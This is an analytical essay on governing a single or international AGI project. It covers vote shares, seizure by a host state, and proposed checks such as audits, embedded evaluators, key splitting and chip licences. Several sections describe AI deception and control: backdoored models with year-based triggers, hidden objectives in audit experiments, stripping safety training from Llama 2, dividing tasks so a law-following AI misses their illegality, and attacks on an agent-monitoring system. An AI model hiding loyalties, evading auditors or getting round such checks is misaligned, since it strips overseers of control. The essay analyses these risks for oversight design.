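The index also assumes that every combination is equally likely, but a small state that relies on the large one for its defence would rarely vote against it. It can also understate the benefit of voting together. If the four small members agreed always to do so, their combined index would fall slightly, from 52% to 50%. But they would probably be stronger, because the large member could no longer win by offering something to the two that were easiest to persuade.

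### The shares in MacAskill's plan

In the plan MacAskill wrote for Forethought, the United States has the same 52%, which Forethought's introduction to the series says would let it "call the shots day to day". It is unclear how much the two-thirds rule for major decisions would restrain it.

If every share carried a vote, the United States and the other eight founders would have 67% between them, barely more than two thirds. The United States would need nearly all the other founders to reach two thirds, or support from countries that joined later. But the shares that companies buy carry no votes, and the draft treaty doesn't specify whether to include them when calculating two thirds.

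If shares that can't vote are left out of the total, the American position becomes much stronger. Once companies owned 22% of the project, the United States would hold 52 of the 78 voting shares, which is exactly two thirds. The same could happen at the start, before the project had sold the 23% it offers to newcomers, because the United States would then hold 52 of 77 shares, or 67.5%. It could make major decisions alone, including amending the treaty.

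The rule that six of the nine founders must agree, which the draft treaty omits, would prevent this. The United States would then need at least five of the other eight, even if it had two thirds of the votes. There are 93 such coalitions. The United States is decisive in all of them and each other founder is decisive in 35, so the American index would be 93 out of 373, or about 25%. Any four of the other founders could block a major decision, so the rule would be far more useful to Canada or the Netherlands than a slightly larger shareholding.

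### When the host takes the project

In July 1956 Egypt seized the Suez Canal from a company whose largest shareholder was the British government. The company's concession had 12 years left, but the canal was in Egypt. Britain and France sent troops, then withdrew under pressure from the United States. Egypt kept the canal and compensated the shareholders. If an American president seized an international AGI project, the other members would have even less hope of recovering their property by force.

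Suppose the members voted against deploying a new model and the US president ordered the contractor to deploy it anyway. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States, probably along with most of the contractor's researchers. American officials could take over copies of the model that were already running, so they would not need the other members' parts of the encrypted weights.

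The other founders could respond by using the kill switches to shut down the American data centres, if the switches still worked. Six of them could also combine their parts of the weights and run the model on the other half of the chips. In theory, seizing its half would leave the United States with an equally well-equipped rival. But the president could choose the moment and prepare for it, while the others would have to agree on a response after he had acted.

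In a footnote to *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a forum copy of his plan, MacAskill concedes that the United States might not accept the kill switches. He relays a milder alternative in which each founder would own a fixed share of the computing power and could destroy its own chips if the others broke the agreement. A founder could then keep its chips from helping the United States dominate everyone else, but it couldn't destroy the American ones.

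Bostrom compares the shareholders he expects to resist a seizure with the prominent local families that multinationals sometimes take on as partners when building in countries with unreliable courts. But a president could buy the shareholders' support by promising them a good price or a stake in whatever replaced the company.

The host might not need to seize anything, because it could classify the project's research and forbid the contractor to share it with foreigners. Forethought notes that American rules on arms exports made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information from military satellite programmes. Congress could also pass a law like the one in 1946. A treaty that the Senate had publicly approved would be harder to overlook than Roosevelt's secret promises, but American courts generally follow a later law even if it breaks an earlier treaty.

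### Would the leading state accept less?

MacAskill gives the United States so much control because he doubts it would join for less. If the country can build AGI alone, the alternative to his plan is that other countries have no say. He thinks a few restrictions on the most important decisions would bring most of the benefits of an international project.

Intelsat partly supports him. The United States had the money and technology to build the satellites alone, and no foreign government had put much pressure on it to share them. It shared them because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. But it insisted on a majority of the votes, and it kept the negotiations out of the United Nations, where poorer countries would probably have asked for one vote each.

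Other countries have more to bargain with over AI than they had over satellites. The United States depends on the Dutch company ASML for machines that make advanced chips and on Taiwan's TSMC to manufacture the chips. These countries could lose their advantage once the United States had enough chips to build AGI or could make them at home. Anderson's warning to Churchill would apply to the Netherlands too, because the best time to demand a real share of control is before the leader can finish the project alone. MacAskill suggests that a small group of democracies agree on their terms before they approach the United States. They would have to trust each other, because the United States could offer one of them a better deal to leave the group.

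Even if the United States would refuse better terms, its allies shouldn't necessarily accept poor ones. By joining, they would fund the project, help secure its chip supply and stop their own frontier training. If the checks then failed, they would have strengthened an American monopoly and given up their chance to compete with it. Joining makes sense for them only if their votes and switches would restrain the United States more than their independence would. That condition is easy to meet for a country with no prospect of building frontier AI, but harder for a group of countries that could together become a serious competitor.

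MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since he wrote the plan. In the forum copy, he says he now thinks it more likely that AI will speed up its own development only moderately and that ordinary commercial incentives will solve alignment. If he is right about either, there is less need for a monopoly and less reason for America's allies to help build one.

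## Would the proposed checks hold?

Votes in an international project matter only if the people who run it respect the result. The same is true of the other checks proposed for a single project, from limits on its business to locks on its model weights. Some would work well against careless or dishonest staff, but it is much harder to design one that would restrain the project's leaders once their AI is far stronger than everyone else's.

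### A project that only trains models

Forethought suggests that the project could do only pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. The project would then test the resulting models for catastrophic dangers. Private companies would adapt the models and sell products built on them. In a more detailed version of the idea, more than five companies would compete to do this. The project could train its models further only where its own work required it, for example to turn them into AI researchers.

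This would keep the project from charging monopoly prices or withholding AI from the public. It would also end the domestic race to train larger models, because only the project could train them. But the exception for AI researchers is large, since AI that can improve AI can probably write malware too. Inspectors might also be unable to tell safety testing from building a weapon, because testers have to make a model as good at hacking as they can to find out whether it could hack a power station.

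The line between the stages has also become less useful. Developers now get much of their progress from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks after pre-training and receives rewards for success. If private companies could do unlimited reinforcement learning, they would soon be racing again. If only the project could do it, its mandate would no longer be narrow. The companies would also need either copies of the weights, which would give thieves more targets, or access to the project's computers, which the project could cut off.

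To enforce the mandate, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a civilian board of technical experts with legal powers from Congress. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which has up to five members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, with no more than three from one party. That board can only make recommendations about nuclear weapons plants, whereas hers could forbid the AGI project from continuing. The technical staff would have to convince a supermajority of the board that it was safe to continue, both before and after pre-training, before any internal use, and before giving the AI each new permission.

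She treats power concentration as a serious problem but outside the scope of her proposals. She would limit the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to stop it from becoming too powerful, so an AI that obeyed the president perfectly might pass every test. A board that enforced a narrow mandate would also have to ask what the project was using its AI for, and a president who disliked the question could leave board seats empty.

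### Bans on lobbying, media ownership and profit

A project with the best AI could become very rich and spend the money on politics. Forethought suggests limiting the project's profits and banning it from lobbying and investing in media, which would make this harder. Courts and government auditors could enforce these rules fairly easily, because payments leave records.

The proposed checks might come too late, though. US law already bars federal agencies from spending public money on covert propaganda or on campaigns urging people to lobby Congress. In December 2015, the Government Accountability Office found that the Environmental Protection Agency had done both while promoting a water regulation on social media. The regulation had already been final for months, and the agency disputed the finding.

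The bans also wouldn't cover some of the easiest routes to influence. The project's contractors could lobby for it with their own money. If the project's AI already answered millions of people's questions about politics, a president could use it to sway public opinion without having the project buy a newspaper.

The limit on profit is probably the most useful of these rules, because a project that earned nothing would have to keep asking Congress for money, unless private investors paid for the computing.

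### Published rules and AI that obeys the law

Some developers publish the rules they want their models to follow. Anthropic, for example, tells Claude in a published constitution not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Users can then compare a model's behaviour with the text. If the project published its rules and its AI gave slanted answers about an election, journalists could show that it was breaking them.

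But outsiders can check only the models they can use. Anthropic's constitution covers its general models but not some specialised ones. A national project would probably write separate, secret rules for its military models, which are the ones most useful in a coup.

Training the AI to refuse unlawful orders would help even where nobody was watching. Apart from the gaps in the law itself, the main weakness is that an AI can judge an order only by what it knows. The project's leaders could show it a forged warrant. They could also divide the work so that each copy of the AI might see nothing illegal in its part, asking one to list an opposition party's donors, another to find out which of them owe tax, and a third to draft routine letters about audits.

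The leaders could also retrain the AI so that it no longer refuses. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. The altered model then answered the vast majority of harmful requests. Newer models may be harder to alter, but a project's own engineers would have the weights, the training code and plenty of chips. A law-following AI is therefore reliable only if there are reliable controls on who can retrain it.

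### Looking for secret loyalties

Independent auditors could search each model for a secret loyalty before anyone relied on it. To test this kind of audit, Anthropic researchers in 2025 gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that had the weights and training data all succeeded, while the fourth, which could use the model only as a customer would, failed. Auditors of an AGI project would need the same access as the successful teams, and the project would control that access.

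A loyalty designed to survive an audit would be harder to find. In an earlier Anthropic experiment, models wrote safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it said 2024. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. An auditor who never mentioned 2024 would have missed it, and a real plotter could choose a trigger that nobody would guess.

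Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how humans might lose control of AI, makes a similar point about safety tests in general in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). He says it is very difficult to make sure that results apply outside the test settings. Auditors could reduce the problem by examining the model's training as well as its behavior. They would have to repeat this for every new model, and they couldn't safely use the project's existing AI to help, because it might be protecting a loyalty of its own.

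### What embedded evaluators have shown in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting outside evaluators work inside their companies, the closest thing yet to independent auditors inside an AGI project. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged documents and the design of the models are off limits. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing the redacted material. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing Anthropic's work on chemical and biological weapons, needs permission to publish.

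Access of this kind has given outsiders information they could not have got otherwise. In a separate project that began before the embedding scheme, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and concluded in November that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic had earlier published a figure of 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included unreleased models.

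Shorter visits have been useful too. METR reports that one of its staff spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. A similar exercise at OpenAI, with someone from Redwood Research, also found new weaknesses. Outside review can also change what a company publishes. In May METR (2026) released two versions of its review of an Anthropic risk report, and said it expected the public report to change in the ways the updated version anticipated.

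Evaluators can't make a company act. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her reading, Anthropic had already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy. Her view did not oblige Anthropic to agree or to slow down. Anthropic's redactions also kept readers from fully checking METR's reasoning. Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, wrote "We redacted a lot" in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He defended this partly by saying that the details were commercially sensitive. That may well be true, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same reason.

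OpenAI's scheme is weaker. Sam Altman promised in September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-level access, and on 16 November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the work but says the access is nothing like an employee's. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's internal chat, and none of them is checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Apollo may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which in a single project would be the most important models to know about.

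Evaluators' financial ties to AI companies are another difficulty. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment from AI companies but gets free use of their models. Anthropic is paying another evaluator, Accenture, with which it already has a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter in which evaluators argue that nobody with other significant business at a company should evaluate it.

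Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic compares its scheme to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but concedes that the parallel is imperfect. One large difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal power over the bank. Even they can fail, as when Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors.

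A single project would probably be harder to evaluate than these companies. Altman made his promise after Anthropic made one, and a monopoly would have no competitor to put it under such pressure. A government project could classify what a company can only redact, and evaluators who disputed this in public might go to prison. If METR quarrels with one company, it can still work with others, but a quarrel with the only project would end its access to frontier AI.

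### Protecting people who speak up

Evaluators depend on employees who tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three researchers on the grounds that they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. One of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues were now afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones. That fear would make an evaluator's work harder, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

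Hastings-Woodhouse wants an AGI project to have a formal channel for dissent, modelled on one at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. A panel of three people from outside the employee's chain of command would consider each complaint and try to settle it. The employee could stay anonymous by sending a representative, and could appeal. Any technician could also halt a training run immediately, as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. A saboteur could abuse this power, but only briefly, because longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people.

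The law would also need to change. It protects contractors' employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, which is hard to prove about an AI that hasn't yet harmed anyone. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking up would make a catastrophe less likely. She adds that nobody has tested whether existing protections cover internal dissent channels.

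These measures work best while many people can see what the project is doing. Suppose that each employee who knows about an abuse has a 3% chance of reporting it, whatever the others do. If 100 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 95%. If secrecy and automation leave only five who know, the chance falls to 14%. Better legal protection would raise the 3%, but people who never learn of the abuse still couldn't report it.

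### The same AI for Congress, courts and the opposition

Congress, the courts and opposition parties could examine the project better if they had access to AI as good as the project's. They could use it to review thousands of pages of test results, find gaps in a government lawyer's argument or detect a propaganda campaign. Congress would have to make this access a legal right, because otherwise the project could withdraw it when they asked awkward questions.

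It also matters whose computers the AI runs on. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general found that five CIA employees had improperly accessed computers on a network the agency had set up for Senate staff investigating its treatment of prisoners. If an opposition party used AGI on the project's servers, the project could read the party's plans or quietly give it worse answers. Running the AI on separate servers would prevent the spying, but it would give thieves more copies to steal, and every copy would still contain any secret loyalty in the model.

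Even with an honest copy of the project's AI, a congressional committee would not be on equal terms with the project. If the project ran a million copies and the committee could afford only a thousand, the committee would get far less done. The project might also share only its released models and keep a stronger one. METR's figures for Anthropic show that released models can already mislead outsiders about what a company has internally. A law on equal access would therefore have to cover internal models and set aside computing power for the committee, and an independent auditor would have to confirm that the project was hiding nothing better.

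### Five keyholders

The project could encrypt its model weights and divide the key among several people, so that no one could release the weights alone. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this. Suppose the key is the number 7, and any three of five keyholders should be able to recover it. The project picks a curve where y is 7 when x is 0, such as y = 7 + 2x + x². It then gives each keyholder one of the values of y for x = 1 to 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42.

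Only one curve of this type passes through any three of those points, so three keyholders can reconstruct it and find the 7. Two points fit a different curve for every possible key, so two keyholders can't work out which key is right. Real systems use very large numbers and a slightly different kind of arithmetic. Any three keyholders can block a release by refusing, because the remaining two don't have enough points. If only two refuse, the other three can still go ahead.

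If each of the five keyholders independently had a 10% chance of agreeing to an improper release, at least three would agree only about 0.9% of the time. But suppose the keyholders are the energy secretary, the defense secretary, the project director, a judge and the leader of the opposition in the Senate. The first three work for the president. If they do as he says, he alone can release the weights or block their release, and the other two keyholders can do neither. Even if the three officials didn't follow the president but always voted together, with a 10% chance of agreeing, the chance of an improper release would be 10%, more than ten times as high as with independent keyholders.

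Like the divided weights in MacAskill's plan, a divided key offers no protection once somebody has a usable copy of the model. An insider who copies the decrypted weights no longer needs any keyholder, and the keyholders can't take the copy back. If thousands of officials used an AGI all day, its weights would stay decrypted, so the encrypted copy in storage would protect very little.

Sastry and colleagues discuss a different lock, on the chips, which would start a large training run, or a large job using a finished model, only after several parties had signed it electronically. They compare this to the locks on nuclear weapons that need codes from more than one person. The lock would give the keyholders a say each time somebody used the AI on a large scale, not just once. They stress that the idea is speculative and that nobody has shown such locks would withstand a determined attack. A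 stolen copy of the AI could also still run on chips that don't have the locks.

The chip lock would also create powerful new positions. Anyone with a veto over training runs could demand favours for not using it. The keyholders would also need to know enough about each run to judge it, so more people would be able to leak information about it.

### Why wouldn't the project ignore the rules?

Each of these checks works only if the project's leaders respect a court, a board or a lock, or if someone can make them. Forethought asks what would stop a project from "ignoring the checks and balances once it has huge amounts of power", and says it has seen no plan that comes close to a robust answer. It is unclear who would enforce a judge's order to stop if the leaders' AI could disable the police's computers, predict every move against the leaders and persuade most of the public that the judge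 was corrupt.

One reply is to put the checks in place before the project has that much power. At the start it would depend on Congress for money, on several companies for chips and on staff who could work elsewhere, so each of them could insist on conditions. An early breach would also be easier to notice and punish. But leaders could weaken the checks gradually, with a good reason each time. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy lets the company lower its safeguards if a less careful developer is overtaking it. She thinks a single project could set firmer limits because it would have no domestic rivals, but its leaders could still cite competition from China as a reason to loosen them.

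Another reply is to make sure others have comparable AI. They wouldn't need to match the project, only to detect what it was doing and protect themselves long enough to organise. This is probably the best answer to Forethought's question, but it is awkward for supporters of a single project. If nobody else may do frontier development, the comparable AI has to come from the project itself, and the project could delay it or tamper with it. Companies that had adapted the project's models could keep using their existing copies after a breach, but they would fall further behind each month. Several competing developers would provide this check without needing anyone's permission.

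The project could also remain dependent on others for hardware. Sastry and colleagues note that a few companies dominate the design and manufacture of AI chips and of the machines that make them. Cutting off new chips would slow the next training run, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one, so the project could go on using the AI it had. A stronger check would give each chip a licence that outside overseers had to renew, and the chip would slow down or stop when the licence expired. The project would then need their cooperation to keep operating, and they wouldn't have to send anyone to switch it off.

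For this to work, some of the people renewing the licences would have to be beyond the president's reach, perhaps in allied countries. But Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's data centres cut off from outside networks for security, which would rule out remote switches. Couriers could carry the codes in, but the guards at the door would work for the project. The licences would also have to be short, because the project's AI could use the time between renewals to look for a way around the lock. If they lasted only a day, though, a late courier or a quarrel among the overseers could shut down an AI that hospitals and power companies had come to rely on.

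## What happens after the project succeeds

The project would have achieved its purpose once hospitals and power companies relied on its AI. Somebody would then have to decide who controls the AI, whether the project ends, and who gets the money. These decisions are separate, so a government could close the project and hand its AI to the president, or keep the project going forever and send every citizen a cheque.

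Who controls the AI after the project succeeds depends partly on how the project trained it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) points out that the most obvious approach is to let the project's governing board decide whenever the AI's written rules are unclear or need changing. If the project closed, an AI trained this way would need a new authority to obey, and whoever retrained it could choose that authority.

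### Promises made beforehand

The project's partners can demand promises from its leaders while the project still needs their help. Suppose the leaders promise to close the project within five years of reaching AGI. At first, they would gain 10 units by breaking the promise, but their partners could do 30 units of damage by withholding chips, so they would keep it. After the project succeeds, they might gain 100 units by breaking it. If the AI could design and make its own chips, the partners could do only 5 units of damage, so the leaders would break the promise.

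Economists call this a commitment problem. Ukraine faced one after the Soviet Union broke up. By 1996 it had sent the last Soviet nuclear warheads on its territory to Russia, partly in return for Russia's promise to respect Ukraine's borders. Russia annexed Crimea in 2014.

An AGI project's leaders might keep their word anyway. Will MacAskill argues in a note for Forethought that political leaders don't act only in their country's narrow interest, and that sharing would cost the United States little compared with its enormous gains. This is more convincing about money than about control. A very rich project could give away a tenth of its income with little effect, but people given a real vote could always use it against the project's leaders.

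### The Manhattan Project outlives its purpose

American officials started the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb. In November 1944 an American intelligence team found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near one. Germany surrendered the following May, ten weeks before the first atomic test, but the project carried on, first to defeat Japan and then because of the Soviet Union.

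After the fight over civilian control, the Atomic Energy Commission took over the plants, laboratories and weapons on 1 January 1947, along with about 4,000 government workers and 38,000 contractor employees. Norris Bradbury had agreed in 1945 to run Los Alamos for six months but stayed until 1970. The United States had about nine bombs at the end of 1946 and about 300 by the end of 1950.

In 1946, Congress changed who controlled the Manhattan Project without ending it. The Atomic Energy Act kept a government monopoly on nuclear technology, and private companies couldn't own reactors until 1954. Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974, but another agency took over its weapons work. An AGI project would also have valuable facilities, thousands of staff and probably a foreign rival, so people could easily find a new reason to continue it.

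### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 the United States offered to give its atomic monopoly to an international body. A State Department committee had proposed that a world authority own uranium mines and run all the dangerous stages of atomic work. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it stricter. His version, which he took to the United Nations on 14 June, barred countries from using a Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working.

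The Soviet Union wanted to ban atomic weapons and destroy the existing ones before working out the controls. Each country was asking the other to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have made the Soviet Union admit inspectors and stop its own project while the Americans still had bombs, whereas the Soviet plan would have disarmed the Americans before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Truman told Baruch that "we should not under any circumstances throw away our gun" until the rest of the world could not arm against the United States.

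Soviet leaders also expected America's friends to outvote them in the new authority. Stalin might have refused better terms too, since Beria's bomb project was already ten months old. At the end of December, the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan needed Soviet agreement to go further and never took effect.

A country handing over AGI would face the same argument about who goes first, and would find it even harder to convince the others that it had kept nothing back. Inspectors can watch a country dismantle a bomb, but they can't be sure that it has deleted every copy of a model's weights.

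### Who served poor countries after Intelsat

Intelsat's members changed its terms in the 1970s, as they had promised. They privatised it in 2001 because, according to Forethought, rich countries had stopped supporting it as a treaty organisation. Competition had forced Intelsat to cut its prices in rich countries, and poor countries got the same cuts because it had to charge every country the same prices. The United States also cared less about winning over poor countries once the Cold War had ended.

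The satellites went to a new private company, but the members kept a small intergovernmental body to supervise its public duties. The company had to maintain worldwide coverage and offer access without discrimination. Countries that depended heavily on Intelsat could also get contracts that protected their capacity and prices for up to 12 years. Governments could enforce these obligations to some extent because they kept the registrations for the orbital positions and radio frequencies that the company used.

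Intelsat's general duties survived a private equity takeover in 2005 and a bankruptcy in 2020, but the price protection ended in 2013. By then, many of the countries it had protected could use undersea cables or other satellites. If a single AGI project sold its business on similar terms, its poorest customers might have nobody else to buy from when the price protection ended. The project would also, by design, have no competitors like those that pushed Intelsat towards privatisation.

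### Expiry dates

Forethought wants an international project's arrangements to be explicitly temporary, partly because AGI could help people design better ones later. Permanent terms would be hard to write today. If votes were allocated by population, for example, a country might gain control by creating millions of digital citizens. Fixing each country's share of the votes would prevent this, but could become very unfair as populations changed.

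MacAskill's draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, and lets an expert committee decide when the project has reached AGI. Members who liked the temporary terms would have a reason to argue that it hadn't. A lot could also change in those five years if AI is doing the research.

The effect of a deadline depends on what happens if the members miss it. Intelsat's temporary agreement stayed in force until a new one replaced it, which favoured the United States. The AGI draft sets a deadline but no penalty for missing it. If the old terms continued, the United States could keep its 52% of the votes by refusing to agree to anything else. If the project's permission to train new models ran out instead, the United States would have more reason to compromise. But the project could still use the AI it already had, and a small member could demand favours in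 return for its agreement.

### The AGI convention

MacAskill has also proposed what Forethought calls an "AGI Convention", where countries would do much of their bargaining before anyone had won. The United States would promise in advance to pause frontier development for a month and host the convention once a panel of experts, guided by technical and economic measures, decided that AI was about to start improving explosively. Other countries could send delegates if they verifiably paused too.

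Delegates to the convention MacAskill proposes would draft treaties on further AI development and on whether many people or only a few should have superintelligence. They would also consider how to protect democracy once machines could replace soldiers and police, and who should own resources in space. MacAskill wants the convention to happen while other countries can still make effective threats, such as threatening to withhold essential equipment, but late enough for politicians to take the danger seriously.

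Chinese models have always been at least four months behind American ones, so the United States would probably keep its lead through a one-month pause. But a month is very little time to write treaties. Intelsat's members negotiated from February 1969 to May 1971 over satellites alone. MacAskill expects countries to do most of the drafting beforehand, as they often do with constitutions.

People might also disagree about when to start the convention. One reader of Forethought's note worried that a benchmark could trigger it too early, or that countries would wait for an intelligence explosion that never came and neglect more gradual dangers. Ajeya Cotra's claim that Anthropic has already crossed a threshold in its own safety policy raises the same problem.

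MacAskill raises the objection that the treaties could not be enforced, because the United States might soon have all the power. He replies that the United States might choose to obey them, or that the treaties could require further development to happen within an international project. The second reply works only if the other members keep control of something the United States needs. He also suggests that AI researchers could form a union and refuse to work past the threshold unless the United States kept its promise to pause.

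### The Windfall Clause

*Democratising AI* (2023) treats sharing AI's profits as a separate goal from sharing decisions about AI. The best-known plan for sharing profits comes from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020). An AI company would sign a contract, before it became extremely rich, promising to donate part of its profits if they ever exceeded a large share of the world's output, such as 1%. A separate organisation would receive and distribute the money, and as a party to the contract it could sue a company that didn't pay.

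In an earlier paper also called *The Windfall Clause*, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) suggest rates that rise like those of an income tax. Suppose the world's output is $100 trillion a year and one company makes a profit of $4 trillion.

| Part of the profit | As a share of world output | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| First $100 billion | Up to 0.1% | 0% | Nothing |
| Next $900 billion | 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $9 billion |
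| Last $3 trillion | 1% to 10% | 20% | $600 billion |

The company would owe $609 billion, or about 15% of its profit. The money would come from its shareholders. If the distributor divided it equally, everyone on Earth would get about $75 a year. If four companies made $1 trillion each instead, they would owe $9 billion each, or $36 billion in all. So the clause would raise far more from a single project than from several competitors. A single company would therefore have a strong reason to split its profits among subsidiaries, unless the contract counted them together.

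The rate rises to 50% on profits above 10% of world output. A company with a $40 trillion profit would owe $16.8 trillion. It would keep about $23 trillion, more than three times what the US government spends in a year, and would still own the AI.

Signing early matters because the promise has a low expected cost while success is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues imagined a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of making $5 trillion a year from AI by 2060. They put the expected cost of signing at about $650 million in 2010 dollars, only about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave away in 2015. If the chance were 20%, the expected cost would be about $13 billion. Directors have to act in the company's interests, so they would find a promise that large harder to justify.

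O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxes might be better overall. But a tax needs a political majority and mostly benefits people in the country that collects it, whereas a contract needs only the company's consent and can direct money to any country. They also worry that companies would evade the clause, and doubt that it could stop a company from deliberately breaking its promise. Their plan focuses on private companies, so a government project would need a different instrument, such as a law or a treaty.

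### Public wealth funds

In April 2026, OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a paper on preparing for superintelligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026). Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* says the fund would include citizens with no investments of their own. The Decoder reports that it would pay the proceeds of AI growth directly to citizens.

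Such a fund could hold the government's shares in AI companies. If it owned 5% of the company with a $4 trillion profit, and the company paid out all of its profit, the fund would get $200 billion. That would be nearly $600 for each American, but people in other countries would get nothing.

Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, wants funds like this to have few or no votes, so that politicians can't use them to control what AI says. He would also keep them separate from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. This is a sensible protection against political interference, but citizens would own part of the company with little or no say in it as shareholders.

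### Why a dividend doesn't give people control

Kalash mentions Alaska's oil fund, which pays residents a yearly dividend. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later ruled that he could. Alaskans could at least vote, and in 2018 they elected a governor who had promised larger payments. People who received money from an AGI project but had no vote over it couldn't do that, and if AI had taken their jobs, they couldn't strike either.

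To share control of the project, people would need a vote that could stop it from deploying a model, or the power to dismiss its leaders. Having their own copy of the AI would also help. Receiving a dividend would not give them any of these. Several Gulf monarchies, for example, share a good deal of oil money with their citizens but allow them little say in government.

A dividend would still be worth having. It could keep people out of poverty and help them pay for lawyers, newspapers and political campaigns. A believable promise of one might also make rivals less desperate to win the race, though a government that feared conquest would want much more than money.

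### The danger of closing too soon

Some people worry more that the project would end too early. If it published its model weights or let its members resume frontier training, less careful developers could build on its work, and nobody could take back published weights. Its researchers would also need new jobs. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States and other countries paid for civilian research by former Soviet weapons scientists because they feared the scientists would sell their skills abroad.

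*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) discusses a way to share the benefits of AI but not the most dangerous technology. Everyone could use safe AI systems, but the strongest would stay restricted until experts and policymakers were confident that people could develop and use them safely. MacAskill likewise wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, partly so that it can ban particularly dangerous uses.

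The right time to end a monopoly depends on how quickly waiting makes the technology safer to release. Suppose, using invented numbers, that immediate release carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, that this risk halves each year as defences improve, and that each year of monopoly adds a 2% risk of permanent dictatorship. Adding the two risks gives 10% for immediate release, 7% after one year, 6.5% after two and 7.25% after three, so the project should wait about two years. If defences didn't improve, the project should release the technology immediately, and if the monopoly carried no risk of dictatorship, the project should keep waiting.

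The project's own experts would know most about the danger, but they might lose their power and their jobs if they said the danger had passed. Outsiders would need enough access to check the experts' judgement. Under Forethought's draft treaty, releasing the weights or transferring the technology to private companies would need a two-thirds vote. That would make a reckless release harder, but the United States, with 52% of the votes, could block any release or transfer and keep the monopoly for as long as it liked.
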